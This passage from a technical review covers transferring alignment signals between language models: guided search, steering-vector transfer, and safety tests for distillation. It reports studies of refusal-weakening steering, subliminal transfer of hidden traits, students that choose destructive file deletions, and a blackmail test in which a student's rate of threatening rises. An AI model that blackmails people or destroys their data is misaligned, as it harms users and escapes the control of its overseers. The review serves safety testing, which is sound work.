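With such small guides, weak-to-strong search did more harm than good. W2S-AlignTree scored clearly higher than best-of-N on UltraRM, but about the same on the OpenAssistant reward model. Across the four already-tuned large models, W2S-AlignTree changed scores by an average of −0.08 on the OpenAssistant model and +0.34 on UltraRM. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's scores fell on both.

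Larger guides worked better. With the tuned and untuned Llama 3.2 1B, W2S-AlignTree improved all eight models on both scales, by averages of 0.35 and 1.34. The OpenAssistant model rated the tuned Llama guide 1.46 points above its untuned version, but the difference for Qwen 0.5B was only 0.23. Checking that difference first would help screen guides and take little compute.

Ding and colleagues estimate the computation in each round as one run of the large model plus K quick evaluations by small models. This is too low, because the large model needs L steps to write K passages of L tokens, and each step processes K versions of the text. In a search with 100 rounds, four passages per round and five tokens per passage, the large model would write 2,000 tokens, even if the final answer had only 50. Both small models also have to score each passage.

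### Choosing the best of N complete answers

Best-of-N sampling, the simplest of these methods, is equivalent to weak-to-strong search with a single passage that covers the whole answer. It works even with interfaces that can't continue a partly written answer, and it can use an ordinary reward model in place of a pair of tuned and untuned models.

Searching by passage can be much more efficient than choosing among complete answers if quality varies within an answer. Suppose an answer has five passages, each with an independent 50% chance of being good, and the judge always recognizes a good one. Only one answer in 32 is good throughout, so a set of 16 complete answers contains one about 40% of the time. Choosing among 16 versions of each passage in turn uses the same amount of text and succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Real judges make mistakes, which is probably why passage search led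 by only 0.5 to 3.5 points in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

Searching harder isn't always safer, since stronger steering can lead to over-optimization, as Zhou and colleagues themselves warn.

Best-of-N and passage search cannot select a refusal that the large model never writes. If the model refuses a dangerous request 2% of the time, a set of 16 answers has only a 28% chance of including a refusal. Nudging can insert a refusal that the large model would not have written, but only where the large model's confidence is low. If the model complies with high confidence, a more dependable safeguard would be a small judge that can reject all 16 answers and return a fixed refusal.

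## Moving steering vectors between models

A steering vector, which a program adds to a model's activations as the model generates text, depends more on architecture than any other alignment signal does. Two models' layers often differ in width, and even when widths match, each model develops its own internal coordinates during training. Moving a steering vector therefore requires a map from one model's activations to the other's, and fitting that map normally requires the weights of both.

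### Computing a steering vector

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, runs a model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't, then subtracts the average activations:

v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

To steer the model, a program replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h + α · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

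Developers sometimes steer with a probe, a direction meant to detect a concept in the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from the plain difference in mean activations between two groups of texts to one adjusted to separate the groups cleanly. They scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same KL divergence. For truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best probe was never the best steering vector. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better, so the mean difference is the sensible one to transfer.

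### The steps of a transfer

1. Compute the steering vector in the source model.
2. Choose a layer in each model, usually at a similar relative depth.
3. Run both models on the same ordinary texts and record the activations at those layers.
4. Pair the activations that belong to the same place in the text.
5. Fit a map from the source model's activations to the target model's.
6. Apply the map to the steering vector and rescale the result to length one.
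7. Try several strengths in the target model and pick one on examples kept apart from the final test.

The simplest way to pair positions is to use only the last token of each text, where both models have processed all of it. Using every token gives far more data but requires matching positions between the models. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair each token with the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later, so the other model has sometimes processed a few more characters.

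A steering strength that suits the source model may do nothing in the target or ruin its answers, so it has to be chosen again for the target. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) accepts a strength only if it lowers the model's accuracy on legitimate tasks by at most five percentage points. Of the strengths that pass, it uses the smallest one whose benefit is within one standard error of the best.

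### Fitting a linear map

Let x be the source model's activation for some text and y the target model's. A linear map with an offset, also called an affine map, has the form

y ≈ M x + b

where the matrix M has a row for each number in y and a column for each number in x. Ridge regression chooses M and b to minimize

Σ ‖M x + b − y‖² + λ · (sum of the squared entries of M)

with the first sum running over all paired activations. If the columns of X and Y are the activations after subtracting their averages x̄ and ȳ, the solution is

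M = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

b = ȳ − M x̄

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty λ keeps the map from fitting noise, which is a real danger because a map from width 2,304 to width 3,584 has more than 8 million entries.

The penalty also weakens the map along directions in which the source activations vary little across the fitting texts. Along each principal component of those activations, ridge regression keeps a fraction S / (S + λ) of what the unpenalized map would give, where S is the sum of squared deviations along that component. With λ = 100, a component with S = 900 keeps 90% and one with S = 25 keeps 20%. If the fitting texts are encyclopedia articles, the difference between refusing and complying may barely show up in them, and the map could lose much of the direction a developer wants to transfer. Conversations that include some refusals would probably be a better choice.

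The offset b accounts for the two models' different average activations. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel:

(M x₁ + b) − (M x₂ + b) = M (x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the source model's activations have two coordinates, p and q, the target's have one, and the map is 3p − q + 50. Average activations of (2, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it map to 55 and 52, which differ by 3. Mapping the difference (1, 0) also gives 3 if the offset of 50 is left out, but gives 53 if it is included, and 50 of that is unrelated to the behaviour. In a real model, a large offset would turn every steering vector towards the same direction.

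Sadeghi and Becker leave out the offset, and so do Bonás and colleagues. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that adds the offset to the mapped vector. This formula is hard to justify, but their transferred vectors still worked, so the offset was probably small in their models.

With a nonlinear map, a program can still map an activation with and without the steering vector and subtract the results. But the starting activation no longer cancels out, so the difference varies with it instead of being a single vector.

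### Transfer within a model family

Bello and colleagues propose that an affine map connects the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They fitted one from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B using 10 million tokens, adding chat conversations for the tuned versions. When they transferred a vector for mentioning dogs from the smaller model to the larger one, the larger model continued an unrelated sentence with a dog-catcher and fleas. In another test, transferred vectors weakened refusals about as much as the target model's own vectors did.

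Their other evidence is less convincing. On multiple-choice questions about traits such as secretiveness, they compared the 9B model's answers under a transferred vector with its answers under its own vector, and found high correlations and small errors on most tasks. But the answers depend heavily on the questions. If neither vector had any effect, the two sets of answers would have been identical, giving a perfect correlation and zero error.

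They also compared sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, each with its own direction. They used a linear map to predict the 16,384 feature directions of one Gemma model from those of the other. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was about 114, much smaller than for random matrices. They call this strong evidence for their hypothesis.

The result looks more like chance. Feature directions normally have length one, so the error before fitting is the square root of 16,384, or 128. A regression with 3,584 inputs can explain about 22% of the variation in 16,384 unrelated points, which would leave an error of about 113. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. Separate training runs also order features arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect feature 500 in one list to match feature 500 in the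 other. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, and the case for it rests on the steering tests.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, use 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's output embeddings (the vectors that the prediction head holds for each token) to another's. They fit the map without running either model on any text, then apply it to steering vectors from the inner layers. This can work because each layer adds its result to a running total, so part of a vector added early on reaches the prediction head.

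In most tests, vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B steered the 8B model much as its own vectors did. These tests covered behaviours such as sycophancy and short-sighted choices. Among GPT-2 models, transferred vectors usually reduced toxic text about as much as native ones. Each set of tests used models from a single family, where every token has a counterpart. For models from two laboratories, a developer could fit the map on the tokens they share, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

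### Unsafe tool calls in larger siblings

Bonás and colleagues tested transfer on a practical safety problem. A model that can use tools may refuse a request in words and still propose the harmful action, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They had small models respond four times to each of a set of harmful requests and recorded the share of unsafe responses. Their direction weights each activation by how far that share lies above or below average:

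direction = average of (unsafe share − mean unsafe share) · activation

If the mean share of unsafe responses is 25%, a request with a 50% share gets a weight of +0.25, and a request with no unsafe responses gets −0.25. The direction was then mapped to a larger model in the same family. To keep the map small, each model's activations were first reduced to their 256 main directions of variation. The map was fitted only on harmless requests.

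Subtracting the direction mapped from the 8B model of the same family lowered the rate of unsafe calls by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral 3 14B and by 35.15 points in Llama 3.1 70B. No steering strength was selected for Qwen3.5 27B, because neither Qwen model proposed any relevant calls in the tuning scenarios. Accuracy on legitimate tool use changed little across all the interventions in the paper, by between −2.84 and +1.20 points.

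The size of the Llama result is uncertain, since it ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on which model judged the calls. Claude and Grok disagreed on 59% of 952 candidate calls, and no person checked the labels. When Bonás and colleagues steered towards more unsafe calls instead, a direction built from shuffled labels affected the 70B model more than the transferred direction did. Random directions had almost no effect, so they are an easy control to beat. The shuffled-label result suggests that activations from harmful requests can yield a powerful direction even without information about which responses were unsafe.

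The method learns from the contrast between safe and unsafe responses. This is awkward when the source is a trusted model, because a model that almost never misbehaves provides few unsafe responses. Using texts written by someone else that show good and bad behaviour avoids this problem.

Transferred directions also had no consistent advantage over directions computed in the larger model. Anyone who can fit the map has access to the larger model's activations, and could usually compute a direction there by running the contrasting texts through it. Transfer is useful mainly when the smaller model has something the larger one lacks, such as a vector that took a long search to find.

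### Nonlinear maps and mixtures of layers

A linear map between two layers may be too simple for some pairs of models. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to map between a single layer in each model. Bello and colleagues, who published at about the same time, report that Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with affine maps. They add that, unlike in their own work, Oozeer and colleagues trained the map on the same data that produced the steering vectors. That should make transfer easier, but success is then weaker evidence that the models match in general, because the map only has to be accurate for the behaviour in question.

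MATCHA, introduced in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026), reconstructs each target layer from a weighted mixture of all the source layers instead of assuming that each layer has a single counterpart. The weights depend on the prompt. A small network shared by all layers then converts the mixture to the target's coordinates.

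The experiments covered maps between 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A map succeeded on a prompt if the mapped activation was closer to the target model's real activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other. From smaller to larger models, MATCHA succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the same network with layers paired by relative depth and 63% for separate linear regressions for each pair of layers. The linear regressions may have had too little data, because the training set had only 1,030 conversations and the activations have thousands of dimensions.

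The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers, and limiting it to one made the results clearly worse. MATCHA's advantage over pairing layers by relative depth was largest between models from different families, where fixed pairings are least likely to be right. Pairs that included Gemma did worse than the rest.

Better reconstruction also improved results in use, though the gains were smaller. Sudakov and colleagues applied one model's detector for hallucinated answers to activations mapped from another model. In transfers from smaller to larger models, the detector scored 0.693 with MATCHA and 0.664 with relative depth, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their steering test weakened refusals, and MATCHA transferred more of this effect than the other maps.

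### Detecting and steering across families

Sadeghi and Becker moved both probes and steering vectors between their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using ridge regression on neutral text. The two need different maps. A steering vector goes forward from source to target. A probe with direction w scores source activations, so it has to work on an estimate of the source activation made from the target's. If the reverse map is x ≈ N y + c, then

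w · x ≈ w · (N y + c) = (Nᵀ w) · y + a constant

and the transferred probe is Nᵀ w.

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. If the target's probe scored 0.80 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.755. In 11 of 12 cases, steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did. But only three of the 12 cases could be clearly classified by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, so the difference is more a consistent tendency than a firm result.

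A developer could therefore expect a transferred detector to work fairly well in another laboratory's model, but should be less confident about a transferred steering vector. The concepts tested were truthfulness and sentiment, and refusal might behave differently.

Another comparison, by Agarwal (2026), covers all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that transferred directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between transferred and native directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and choosing the best strength for each pair could have raised the figures. It would be surprising if a vector worked better in another model than a vector made for that model, so the safest reading is that the two did about equally well.

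### Late layers and tokenizers

Gorbett and Jana went further by mapping the source model's final activations to the target model's coordinates and using the target's prediction head to predict the next token. The next table shows accuracy on 100 MMLU questions.

| Source model | Prediction head | Source alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | 70 | 69 |
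| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 28 |

A strong source lost little when a weaker model's head read its activations, while weaker sources lost 10 points or more. In open-ended writing, sources with fewer than 4 billion parameters gave poor results with every tokenizer. These results may not carry over to steering with small trusted models, because the source does all the reasoning in this set-up, whereas in steering the large target model does the reasoning and the small one supplies only a direction.

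Among the 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the writing had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of tokens that matched exactly at the same positions. Every good pair had a match rate of at least 0.67 and every failed pair had 0.24 or less, so the correlation mostly reflects two separate clusters. At least some of the failures involved Gemma models, which differ from the others in more than their tokenizer. Lee and colleagues found unusually low similarity between the embeddings of different Gemma 2 models, even though these share a tokenizer. Tokenizers probably explain part of the difference in quality, especially this close to the output, but these pairs aren't enough to determine how much.

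Gorbett and Jana also tried earlier layers of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was zero at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the models' depth, and 70% and 58% (for the two directions) at the last layer. They conclude that the models are compatible in their outputs but not in their reasoning.

That conclusion seems too strong. The prediction head was apparently applied directly to the mapped activations, skipping the target's remaining layers, and this often fails even with a model's own middle layers. A fairer test would insert the mapped activations at the matching layer and run the target's remaining layers. Sadeghi and Becker's transfers took place at about 44% of the models' depth, which suggests that middle layers have more in common than zero accuracy implies.

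### A direction that did not transfer

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer across a larger difference in architecture. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. A refusal direction from one such model, LLaDA 8B, transferred well between English and Chinese within that model but had no measurable effect in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model.

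Shnaidman and colleagues take this as a sign that representations of safety depend on the architecture. But they describe no map between the two models and seem to have added the vector unchanged. Two separately trained networks would have different coordinates even if they shared an architecture, so an unmapped vector would probably fail between them too. The experiment confirms that a map is necessary but doesn't show whether one would have been enough.

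### Do different models learn the same representations?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the idea that networks become more alike as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, two language models differ mainly in their coordinates, and a simple map should transfer almost any steering vector from one to the other.

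Much of the evidence comes from similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar, with 1 as the highest score. These scores can mislead, because a high one can come from the architecture alone. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and only 0.612 between trained ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that CKA no longer rose much with model size once they corrected for the scores that chance would produce. Larger models did share more nearest neighbours, but the distances between inputs did not match more closely. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that such measures give different results because they test for different kinds of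 match.

Steering is a more demanding test, since the transferred vector has to change what the target model does. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used steering to study how simple a map between two models can be. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to write that word. They fitted the map on 6,000 words, then used it to steer the target model towards 300 others. One version of the map could only rotate or reflect the vectors, which preserves all lengths and angles among those it matches. Across model families, this version achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map.

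This is good evidence that models from different laboratories arrange words in a similar shape. But the 92% is relative to the best linear map, not to the target's own vectors. The models in each pair were also similar in size, and a tendency to write *elephant* is much simpler than a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

A steering vector can transfer between models that differ in other ways, as long as the target has a counterpart for that direction and the map finds it. Results across families suggest that such counterparts usually exist for words, sentiment and truthfulness, though the steering effect is often weaker. For complex behaviours, most positive results come from within a family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a 2026 paper that uses steering vectors to explain hidden trait transfer, likewise found that directions transferred between two versions of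 OLMo 3 7B but not reliably between families.

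## Checking what was lost and what came along unasked

A student model can improve at mathematics, programming and following instructions while refusing fewer dangerous requests or picking up a habit from its teacher that nobody was looking for. According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), evaluations of distillation check whether the student keeps the teacher's skills, but not whether safety behaviour transfers. Developers therefore need an acceptance test, a set of comparisons that the student must pass after a transfer before anyone relies on it.

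### Comparison models

| Comparison model | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The target before the transfer | The total change in behaviour |
| The target trained only on the teacher's text | What the teacher's probabilities or scores added |
| A student whose teacher has the same tokenizer | What the tokenizer mismatch cost |
| The target trained on a neutral teacher's answers in the same format | Whether the change came from the teacher's behaviour or from the training itself |

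Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, show why the neutral teacher is worth the extra training run. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B to delete files and accounts, had it write plans for harmless tasks, discarded every plan that mentioned deletion, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, this student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untouched model.

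Part of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. Two control students also chose a destructive action first, 16.4% of the time when the teacher had learned random harmless tasks and 6.9% when it had learned reversible actions in the same format. The short plans apparently taught students to act at once. When the agents could look things up before acting, both control students fell to about 5%, while the student of the deleting teacher stayed at 24.9%.

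The same-tokenizer pair is an imperfect reference. Its teacher usually comes from the student's own family, so it may be weaker than the teacher from another laboratory. The teacher may also share the student's base model, which makes it easier for hidden traits to pass to the student. If a small model steers a larger one without any training, the main comparison is with the larger model on its own. Each pair needs its own test because some small models make the larger one worse.

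### What to measure

Developers should test refusals on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful ones. XSTest includes safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones to test for unnecessary refusals. The teacher's score on harmless requests is a poor predictor of the student's. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher steered towards refusal refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students distilled from it did not refuse excessively.

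Honesty tests should include subjects on which the teacher itself misleads people, and should be run in several languages. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, asked models about subjects the Chinese government censors. One model, MiniMax M3, was surprisingly honest in English, but its answers became far more censored when Conmy translated the questions into Mandarin.

The tests should also vary the chat template, using the target's own template, plain text without a template, and any other format that appeared in training.

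Capability tests are still necessary, but they can't replace the other tests. Dang and colleagues' student scored 65.7% on MMLU and 73.2% on GSM8K, close to the untouched model's 68.4% and 70.4%. Yet when its actions took effect in a simulated environment, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untouched model.

### How many prompts a test needs

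Suppose the target refused 95% of harmful requests before the transfer, and developers want to notice a fall to 90%. If p and q are the two refusal rates, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

prompts. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, the formula gives 7.85 · 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per model.

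Smaller differences take far more prompts to detect. Telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300 prompts per model. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, which is enough to tell a wrongful refusal rate of 5% from one of 12%, but not from one of 8%.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because a paired test uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the new model stops refusing 6% of the prompts and starts refusing another 1%, about 220 prompts are enough to detect the change in refusal rate.

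A finding of "no significant difference" is a bad reason to accept a model, since a small enough test would almost never find a significant difference. Developers should decide in advance how large a drop they can tolerate, and accept the model only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one. If both models refuse 95% of 430 separate prompts, the 95% interval for the difference is about 2.9 points either way, which rules out a 5-point drop. Even a model that refuses all 430 prompts could still comply with up to about 0.7% of similar ones.

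Testing on more prompts also doesn't measure how much the result depends on the training run. Dang and colleagues' 35.5% is the average of three runs that differed only in their random seed and had rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The standard error of that average is about 15 points, regardless of how many tasks each student attempts. Developers therefore have to test the exact model they plan to use, and train several copies if they want to judge the method.

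### Whether refusals survive distillation

Distillation on harmless text can weaken refusals even within a model family. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three tuned models into smaller tuned models from the same families. They used 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and a loss that weighted the answers and the teacher's probabilities equally. Some students trained with their family's chat template and others with plain text, but all used the chat template in testing.

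The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks, so lower is better. The text-only students learned from the dataset's answers without a teacher.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Text only, chat template | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
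| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on both benchmarks. For Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, training on text alone reduced safety about as much, so the teacher's probabilities probably weren't the cause. For Llama on HarmBench, distillation reduced safety by 17 points more than text alone did. Using plain text instead of the chat template usually preserved more refusals, but the students also learned less. Their overlap with reference answers was about 24, compared with 29 or 30 with the template.

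Budathoki and colleagues also varied the teacher's and student's templates separately and concluded that the student's matters most, but their results suggest that the combination matters more. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. This is a concern for transfer between laboratories, where each model would normally receive the conversation in its own chat template. The study only paired models from the same family, so it is unknown whether pairs from different laboratories would lose as much.

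There is less evidence on transfer between different tokenizers. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports results for Llama 3 8B trained on answers from Meditron 7B, a medical model built on Llama 2, which has a different tokenizer. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave 23 unsafe answers before training and 43 after, an increase too large to be chance. But the teacher gave 33 unsafe answers itself and can hardly be considered a trusted model, so the experiment mainly shows that imitating medical answers can erode safety.

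A small teacher may also make a larger student less useful. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when students learned safety from a teacher's written reasoning, their safety did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or capability. Small teachers reduced students' general usefulness more than larger teachers did, for example when a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher taught 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models.

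### Preferences hidden in number sequences

Distillation can also transfer traits that appear nowhere in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A hidden instruction tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers.
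3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student with the same base model trains on the remaining numbers, without the hidden instruction.
5. Researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A toy version with a small image network helps explain why the student often names the owl. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs. The teacher learns to recognize digits. A student with the same starting parameters trains only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it also learns to classify digits. All the outputs depend on the same inner layers, so copying some of them probably moves those layers towards the teacher's. If the student had different starting parameters, the same adjustment would not have the same effect.

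The spare outputs give the student exact numbers to copy. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* describes hidden transfer as unsurprising when a student trains on the teacher's full token probabilities. The puzzle is why it also happens when the student trains only on the tokens the teacher wrote.

An independent reproduction confirms that it does, though not in every model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and compared it with a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. In the most striking case, the Qwen2.5 7B student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. Students trained on chess moves also picked up preferences, though less strongly. The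 effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

The training had side effects too. On questions about animals, the share of Qwen's answers that named a single animal as requested fell from about 99% to 50%. Qwen also became less likely to decline questions about politicians. A developer who checked only for the expected preference would have missed both changes.

How strongly a preference transfers depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues compared updating all the weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, the fully updated student named the cat 3% of the time, while a LoRA student limited to one direction per matrix named it 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full updates also transferred the preference strongly,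 although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had treated the effect as a by-product of LoRA.

A test for hidden traits should therefore repeat the planned training method and ask a broad range of questions. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers. Training can also strengthen related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Across 900 comparisons with 30 candidate answers each, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 75.3% of cases. Chance alone would give about 97%, so the transfer was still partly specific to the teacher's favourite.

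Hidden traits can outlast a single round of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of Qwen models in which each student became the next teacher. The original models expressed the trait in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one round and was still 21.1% after ten.

### The steering-vector explanation

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the hidden instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. The paper computes the teacher's vector from its activations with and without the instruction. Adding this vector to a model without the instruction made it generate numbers that transferred the trait. Removing the vector from a teacher with the instruction prevented nearly all of the transfer.

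Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in almost the same direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all.

This account also explains why a shared base model matters. A vector for loving owls makes a model mention owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student with the same base model can imitate those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of owls. In a different model, the vector for loving owls affects numbers differently. Steering OLMo 3 7B with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same traits.

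The explanation predicts that a trait won't transfer if steering can't produce it directly. Across 16 animals, the effect of steering and the student's later preference had a correlation of 0.75. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering had no effect for frogs or rabbits, and neither preference passed to the student. But Feng and colleagues later transferred both preferences strongly between copies of the same model, using LoRA with one direction per matrix and a higher learning rate. So a failed steering test is weak evidence that a trait is safe to ignore.

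### Traits that pass between model families

Number sequences can occasionally transmit a teacher's preference to a student with a different base model. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. The Qwen student named it in 57% to 80% of its answers.

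Ordinary language transfers much more between model families. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the teacher had a hidden preference, such as for Catholicism, and gave short answers to everyday instructions. Filters removed visible references to the preference, but students from other families still acquired it. With Gemma 3 as the teacher, Llama and Qwen students named the preferred subject in 12% to 96% of their answers, depending on the student and the preference, compared with 0% after training on a neutral teacher's answers.

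At least part of this "phantom transfer" seems to come from semantic content that the filters missed. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the answers that passed the filters contained a word associated with Catholicism, such as *grace* or *reverence*. When a different model filtered newly generated answers, students trained on them named Catholicism about half as often. Any model that understands English can learn from such hints, so using a different base model gives little protection.

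Conmy found the same pattern with traits that matter more for safety, using two tests. The blackmail test gives a model information it could use as a threat and a goal that conflicts with its company's plans. The other test counts how many documented facts about politically sensitive subjects in China a model denies.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 5% | 26% |
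| False denials | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | about 1% | about 35% |

Only four of the 20,000 general prompts touched on subjects that are sensitive in China. Conmy removed those four before training, so the false denials must have come from other answers, possibly ones about politics in general. The blackmail result shows that a smaller teacher can pass a bad trait to a larger student from another laboratory. Whether this happens depends on the student, since Qwen3.5 9B almost never blackmailed after the same training.

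Deleting the most suspicious examples is a weak remedy. In both Conmy's experiment and Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, blackmail seemed to be linked to the teacher's answers to role-play prompts. When Conmy deleted those prompts, the blackmail rate stayed at 26%, but replacing the teacher's answers with another model's lowered it to 9%. Google DeepMind found that dropping the prompts barely helped, while using answers from other models removed the behaviour. A student with no examples of how to behave in role-play apparently infers it from the teacher's other answers.

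Agents' behaviour may also transfer between model families, but the evidence is weaker. Dang and colleagues used a deletion-prone Llama model to teach three Qwen2.5 7B students, and the rate of destructive first choices rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%. The rate rose to 35.4% and 37.4% in two of the students but fell to 3.6% in the other.

### Choosing a teacher

Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's prevents much of the trait transfer that can occur through number sequences, which is an advantage of transfer between laboratories. It offers much less protection when the teacher writes ordinary text. Developers should therefore test the teacher for bad traits before training and the student for the same traits after, even if the training text looks harmless. If the teacher has a known flaw, developers can have another model answer the prompts most likely to bring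 it out.

The same barrier may block subtle traits that developers want to pass on. A trusted model's caution might affect many small choices in its writing without appearing as an explicit refusal or warning. A student with the same base model could pick up some of that caution from unrelated text, while a student from another family might not. This is an inference from the experiments on unwanted traits, none of which tried to pass a desirable trait between families through unrelated data.

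Direct examples are a safer way to pass on good behaviour. When Conmy supplemented the Qwen teacher's 20,000 answers with 660 questions about China and Gemma's honest answers to them, the Llama student's rate of false denials fell from over 30% to about 5%.
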